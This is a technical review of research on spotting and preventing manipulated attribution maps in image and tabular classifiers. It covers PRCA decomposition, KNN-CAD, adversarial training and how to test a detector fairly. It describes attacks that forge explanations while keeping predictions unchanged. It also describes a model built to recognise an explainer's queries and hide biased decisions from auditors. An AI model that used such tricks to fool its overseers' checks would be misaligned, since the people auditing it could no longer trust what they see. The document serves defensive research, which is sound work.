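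Any detector that uses attribution maps should be compared with one that uses only the images, because the maps take extra time to compute and are worthwhile only if they reveal something that the image does not. Vardhan and colleagues provide some evidence that the maps do. They compared their system with MagNet, which uses reconstruction networks trained on the images. On MNIST, MagNet detected between 84% and 100% of altered images, depending on the attack, with a false-alarm rate of 0.50%. Their benign-only system detected 100%, with a false-alarm rate of 0.62%. It also had separate networks for each predicted class, so the maps may not account for the whole improvement.

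Some recent work still detects attacks from the image. *FeatureLens* (2025) uses small classifiers that measure properties of the image, and frequency and gradient features were the most influential in its analysis. It uses attribution methods to explain the detector's decisions, not as input for detection.

### Small pictures and mismatched labels

The benign-only experiments support an important part of the proposed check by showing that a detector can recognise unusual attribution maps without examples of attacks. However, they used very small images. An MNIST map has 784 scores, and benign maps of the same class line up well because the digits are centred and similar in size. A 224 by 224 map has 64 times as many scores, and the object can be almost anywhere. MNIST also has about 6,000 training images per class, while ImageNet has about 1,300. A reconstruction network or PCA model for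 ImageNet would therefore have to learn a much more varied set of maps from fewer examples per class.

These main experiments used published attacks designed only to change the prediction. An attacker who also controls the attribution map can try to remove the side effects that these detectors rely on, as explanation-preserving attacks do.

Prediction-preserving attacks also remove a cue that may have helped the class-by-class detectors of Ko and Lim and of Vardhan and colleagues. In those experiments, every altered image had a wrong label, so the detector compared its map with maps of the wrong class. If an altered 4 is labeled 9, its map may look abnormal simply because the image still shows a 4. After a prediction-preserving attack, the label is still 4 and the detector compares the map with those of other 4s, so it can detect the attack only if the map looks unusual for a 4.

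These experiments do not separate the two effects, but a further test could. The experimenter would score each altered image's map twice, against benign maps of the predicted class and against benign maps of the true class. If only the score against the predicted class were high, the detector would mainly be responding to the mismatch with the label. If both scores were high, the attack would also have made the map itself unusual, which would be more encouraging for detecting forged maps with correct labels.

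## Experiments on deliberately manipulated explanations

No one appears to have published a test of whether deliberately manipulated attribution maps can be distinguished from benign ones after reduction with t-SNE, UMAP or kernel PCA. Public security agencies don't seem to have run one either. The closest agency publication is the white paper from Germany's BSI on the problems and limits of explanation methods, written for experts helping to implement the AI Act. The closest uses of UMAP concern ordinary adversarial examples. Klawikowska and colleagues reduced explanation signatures, and Steinberg and Munro reduced activations. Vardhan and colleagues included attacks on the attribution map in a separate test of ExAD, which uses none of these reduction methods.

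A few other experiments do involve manipulated explanations and bear on individual steps of the proposed check.

### Splitting a manipulated map into components

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, examined which part of a manipulated LRP map the attack had changed. Their method, principal relevant component analysis (PRCA), works on activations inside the network. At each location in an intermediate layer, the activations form a vector $a$. A context vector $c$ describes how the class score responds to small changes in these activations. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, the relevance that passes through them is

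$$R = (U^\top a)^\top (U^\top c)$$

PRCA chooses the directions that make the average of $R$ over many images as large as possible. They are the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues of

$$\Sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[a c^\top + c a^\top\right]$$

If $c$ were equal to $a$, PRCA would be PCA without subtracting the mean. The two methods differ most when activations vary widely along a direction that does not affect the class score, because PCA would keep that direction while PRCA would drop it.

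LRP can then pass relevance back to the pixels through only the chosen directions, which gives one map for the leading components and another for the remainder. Under mild assumptions, the two maps add up to the full map.

Chormai and colleagues fitted PRCA to activations from 500 training images of a single ImageNet class, "tibetan terrier", in the network VGG16. They then manipulated the maps of the 50 validation images of that class. For each image $x$ they used the attack from *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, which searches for an altered image $x'$ that minimises

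$$\lVert h(x') - h^t\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\lVert f(x') - f(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the LRP map for the terrier class, $h^t$ is the target map and $f$ gives the class probabilities. The first term moves the map towards the target, and the second keeps the prediction unchanged. Each target was the genuine map of a random image from another class, rather than a square or a line of text.

They also rescaled each target so that its scores added up to the same total as the original map's. If the original summed to 12 and the target to 8, they multiplied the target by 1.5. The totals of the original and manipulated maps were highly correlated, so a defender who stored every map's total, as suggested earlier, would have learned little from those totals.

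The attack worked, in that the manipulated maps were on average closer to their targets than to the originals by mean squared error. When Chormai and colleagues kept only the first PRCA component, the resulting maps were instead closer to the originals.

The remainder seems to cancel part of the original explanation, which is still present in the first component, and add the forged one. Its positive scores largely resembled the target map, and its negative scores resembled part of the original map with the sign reversed. For example, if a pixel on the dog scores 5 in the first component and −4 in the remainder, while a pixel highlighted in the target map scores 0 in the first component and 5 in the remainder, the full map shows 1 for the dog pixel and 5 for the target pixel.

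With more components, the partial map came to resemble the target. The attack therefore affected the first component least, and the later components reintroduced the manipulation.

Chormai and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and it covers one class, one layer and one network. They did not calculate a detection rate, which would have required measuring the size of the remainder for unattacked images, since the first component leaves out part of a benign map too.

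### What this implies for the proposed check

If the leading components of attribution maps suppress a manipulation in the same way, a detector that uses only the embedding will miss it, because the useful signal will be in the part that the reduction discards. This would be a strong reason to use the reconstruction error. Running PCA before t-SNE or UMAP would cause the same problem, because PCA would remove the altered part first.

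That step is an inference, however, because the two methods differ. PRCA finds directions among the channels of a layer and weights them by their effect on the class score, whereas PCA on attribution maps finds directions among pixel positions based only on how much the maps vary. Even when both are applied to activations, their results can be quite different. Chormai and colleagues compared them by removing patches of an image in order of relevance and measuring how quickly the class score fell, where a lower number means a better map. Across 50 ImageNet classes, the full LRP maps from VGG16 scored 5.97. Keeping one PRCA component improved this to 5.36, while keeping one PCA component worsened it to 7.92. They did not report how PCA performs on manipulated maps.

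The inference is even weaker for copied maps, because a PCA model fitted to benign maps of all classes may leave little more than the copying error in the residual. A model fitted only to terrier maps has a better chance of detecting them, provided the target has a shape that terrier maps lack.

A small experiment could settle much of this. It would involve fitting PCA to the LRP maps of the same 500 training images, then comparing the coordinates and reconstruction errors of the 50 original and 50 manipulated maps. Most of the work is already done, because Chormai and colleagues have published their extended version of the attack code.

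The PRCA result also suggests an image-conditional test that doesn't need an embedding at all. If $h_1(x)$ is the map from the first PRCA component, the anomaly score could be

$$s(x) = \lVert h(x) - h_1(x)\rVert$$

An attack that changes the full map but leaves $h_1$ near the original should raise this score. The defender would have to calibrate the score on benign images of each class, because $h_1$ differs from the full map even without an attack. Nobody appears to have tried this.

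Another experiment in the same paper gives some reason to prefer activations to finished maps. Chormai and colleagues took LRP maps of cartons, summed the relevance in 8 by 8 blocks, removed negative scores, scaled each map to length 1 and divided the maps into four clusters. They then used the distance to each cluster centre to detect the Chinese watermark in 100 other carton pictures, 42 of which had it. None of the four distances worked as well as the relevance in a set of directions that a related method had found inside the network. The comparison somewhat favours those directions, because Chormai and colleagues chose them for having maps that highlighted the watermark. The watermark is also a real feature of the images, so the experiment did not test forged explanations. Still, the proposed check relies on the distance between finished maps, which was the weaker signal here.

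### Models that mislead LIME and SHAP

Carmichael and Scheirer tested their detector, KNN-CAD, on models built to deceive an auditor. The data were tables, not images. LIME and SHAP explain a prediction by querying the model with altered copies of the input, and these copies often look unlike real data. Slack and colleagues had shown how a dishonest company can exploit this. Its model includes a component $d$ that recognises artificial queries:

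$$f(x) = \begin{cases} f_{\text{biased}}(x) & \text{if } d(x)=1 \text{ (real data)} \\ f_{\text{unbiased}}(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Real applicants get the biased decision, while the explainer sees only the harmless rule.

KNN-CAD compares the model's answers to artificial queries with its answers to real people. The auditor first collects real records and the model's decision on each. For a new query, KNN-CAD finds the nearest real records and separates those that received the same decision from those that received another. With $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$ as the typical distances to the two groups, the score is

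$$\zeta = \frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}} + d_{\text{other}}}$$

If records with the same decision as the query are 1 away and the others are 3 away, the score is 0.75. If the model gives the query the opposite decision, the score drops to 0.25, and low scores are suspicious. The reference answers come from the suspect model itself, so the auditor needs no trusted model.

To judge the model as a whole, the auditor measures the area $\Delta$ between the cumulative distributions of scores for real records and for the explainer's queries. Because scores run from 0 to 1, this area is essentially the drop in the average score. Carmichael and Scheirer used three datasets: COMPAS, which covers defendants' risk of reoffending, German credit records, and crime statistics for US communities. They used two versions of the attack on two of the datasets.

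| Dataset | Explainer | $\Delta$ for the honest model | $\Delta$ under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | LIME | 0.11 | 0.30, 0.30 |
| COMPAS | SHAP | −0.02 | 0.20, 0.25 |
| German Credit | LIME | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| German Credit | SHAP | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | LIME | 0.09 | 0.12, 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | SHAP | 0.00 | 0.13, 0.12 |

Any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separated honest from dishonest models for SHAP, while for LIME the threshold had to lie between 0.11 and 0.12. Both ranges were derived from the same results they separate, with only three honest models and five attacks per explainer. The SHAP range looks wide enough to be usable, but the LIME range is so narrow that results from a fourth dataset could easily eliminate it.

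KNN-CAD can also repair explanations by discarding suspicious queries and drawing new ones. Carmichael and Scheirer tested this on COMPAS by measuring how well LIME's ranking matched the features the model actually used. One version of the attack lowered this measure from 0.31 to 0.10, and the repair brought it back to 0.31.

### From tables to images

To apply KNN-CAD to images, the auditor would have to find neighbours using features from a separate, trusted network, because distances between raw pixels are a poor measure of whether two photographs show similar things. LIME blacks out regions of an image, and an honest classifier may well give unusual outputs for these altered images. The honest models in the table already had a higher $\Delta$ with LIME than with SHAP, whose queries are more realistic, and the gap could be wider for images. The auditor would probably need reference images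 with regions blacked out as well.

The larger difference is that KNN-CAD tests the model's decisions and never examines an attribution map. It looks for a model that treats altered queries differently from real data. That trick doesn't help against Grad-CAM or LRP, which use the network's internal values and send no altered queries. KNN-CAD also isn't designed to find a single image altered to forge its attribution map. KNN-CAD's structure would still transfer to the image-conditional test that predicts a map from the most similar benign images.

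Schneider and colleagues tried to detect manipulated Grad-CAM maps directly, using the 35 networks mentioned earlier. According to Carmichael and Scheirer's summary, one method learned from maps labelled as manipulated or genuine and checked whether a map was consistent with those of the other networks. The other method needed no labels and tested whether the suspect model's explanations were as sufficient for reproducing its predictions as the ensemble's were. Schneider and colleagues concluded that detection is difficult without domain knowledge, and that occasional manipulation is particularly hard to find. This is discouraging for the proposed check, which has no domain knowledge beyond its benign reference set and has to assess maps one at a time.

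### Preventing manipulation instead

A defender may prefer to make maps harder to manipulate. One simple way, proposed by Rieger and Hansen in 2020, is to average the maps from several attribution methods. If the defender averages four maps and an attack moves one of them by 8 units without affecting the others, the average moves by only 2. The benefit shrinks if the same alteration moves several maps, which is plausible for methods that all depend on the gradient. Hahnemann and colleagues note that at least 150 explanation methods exist and that a defender could choose among them at random, so an attacker would have to guess which ones to target.

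Averaging discards information that a detector could use. If an attack changes only one of the four maps, that map differs from the other three, and the size of the difference could serve as an anomaly score. Maps from different attribution methods often differ on benign images too, so the defender would have to calibrate this score before using it.

Adversarial training changes the network itself. At every step, the developer attacks the current network and then trains it to label the altered images correctly:

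$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

The inner maximisation finds the most damaging small alteration $\delta$, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights $\theta$. Hahnemann and colleagues tested three ordinary versions of this training, called PGD-AT, TRADES and MART, which consider only the label. They also built an explanation-aware extension of each. The simplest adds a penalty for changes in the map,

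$$\lambda\, d\big(h_\theta(\tilde x),\, h_{\theta'}(x)\big)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the altered image and $\theta'$ stands for the weights before this training. The comparison also included ATEX and CRC, two defences designed specifically for explanations, which train on perturbed images that are not worst-case attacks.

Ordinary adversarial training was very effective against attacks on Grad-CAM maps and outperformed the dedicated defences. Against explanation-preserving attacks, the ordinary and explanation-aware versions performed about equally well. The ordinary versions were also much faster to train, with listed times of 91 to 96 seconds, compared with 589 to 607 seconds for the explanation-aware versions. They also protected against kinds of attack that the training had not anticipated and against a different target map, including in one test where the two targets highlighted opposite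 halves of the image.

All the existing techniques lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5 to 22 percentage points, from a starting point of about 92%. For a service that classifies 10,000 images a day, this would mean 500 to 2,200 more wrong predictions each day. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would send about 100 sound predictions for review each day, without changing any of them.

Many attacks also still succeed after the training. Against attacks that target only the prediction, most versions of adversarial training raised accuracy from 0% to more than 40%, but accuracy stayed below 10% with ATEX and CRC. Hahnemann and colleagues used only CIFAR-10, a small network and Grad-CAM to limit the computation needed. They expect the results to hold for larger networks but have not shown it.

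Stability alone is also a poor goal. Hahnemann and colleagues point out that a network could satisfy some earlier defences by producing the same map for every image, which no attack could change but which would explain nothing. They therefore also measure how much training changes the maps of clean images. Retraining can make a benign reference set out of date, so a defender who combines adversarial training with the proposed check should collect the reference maps after training.

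### How to test the check fairly

An adaptive attacker may try to produce maps that look benign, so a test with only obvious forgeries would be weak evidence of how the check would perform in use. The test should include several kinds of manipulation, with separate results for each.

| Manipulation | Reason to include it |
|---|---|
| A plain square or a line of text as the map | An easy case that allows comparison with published attacks |
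| A map copied from another class, label unchanged | Tests whether the check notices a map that is unusual for the class |
| A map copied from the same class, label unchanged | Leaves only copying errors and the mismatch with the image |
| A map pushed away from the original without a target | Covers attackers who want confusion and not a particular picture |
| A changed label with the original map | Shows whether the check uses the label as well as the map |

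In the last case, a score that uses only the map should do little better than chance. *Revealing Vulnerabilities of Neural Networks in Parameter Learning* (2024) calls this kind of attack "full disguise" and concludes that explanations cannot expose it, because the explanation is legitimate. A good result here from a map-only score would suggest a mistake in the experiment.

The attacks have to be strong. When Hahnemann and colleagues tried to change the label and forge a square with the most obvious objective, the label change dominated the optimization, and only 22.6% of the maps came close enough to the target. They reached the 99.3% success rate mentioned earlier by choosing the most probable wrong class as the new label instead. They also found that forging a map took at least 200 steps to converge, many more than changing the label, so an experimenter who stops early would be testing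 incomplete forgeries. Experimenters should report how many attacks succeeded and the detection rates for the successful ones.

The experimenter should keep some attack types out of all tuning, as when choosing the number of components. Closely related versions of an attack should go in the same group, and the experimenter should hold out target types as well as algorithms.

The experimenter should split the benign images into separate sets for fitting, calibration, tuning and the final test, keeping all images from one patient or one camera in the same set. The reference set must exclude the photographs that the attacks start from and those whose maps they copy. Otherwise a copied map would have its own source as its nearest neighbour. The experimenter should also add random noise to some benign images, with the same maximum size as the attack's changes, and save every image in the same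 file format. If the detector flags the noisy images as often as the attacked ones, it has learned to recognise noise.

The comparison should then use the same false-alarm rates for every method, such as 1% and 0.1%. AUROC can stay in the report but shouldn't determine the ranking, because some detectors with a high AUROC did very badly at a strict threshold. Calibrating at 0.1% takes about 10,000 maps to reach the same relative precision that 1,000 maps give at 1%. In a final test on 10,000 benign images, a perfectly calibrated check would raise about 10 false alarms at the 0.1% rate, and anything from 4 to 17 would be unremarkable.

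The experimenter must fit the embedding to benign maps only, then add new maps one at a time. t-SNE can therefore be used only with a fixed reference plot or a network trained to place new maps. Random methods also need many repetitions. Steinberg and Munro repeated their one-step attack test with 100 random seeds. The standard deviation of UMAP's score was about 0.5 percentage points when the embedding included the altered images from the start, but 4 points when they were added afterwards. PCA's score hardly varied.

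The most important comparison is with simpler methods on the same maps. One baseline should measure the distance to the nearest reference maps in the full space. Another should combine PCA's reconstruction error with the Mahalanobis distance on the retained components. The comparison should also include the image-only detector discussed earlier. Suppose that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the PCA baseline detects 55% of the copied maps, the full-space distance 50% and UMAP 40%. The defender should then use the PCA baseline for detection, though UMAP might still be useful for displaying the results.
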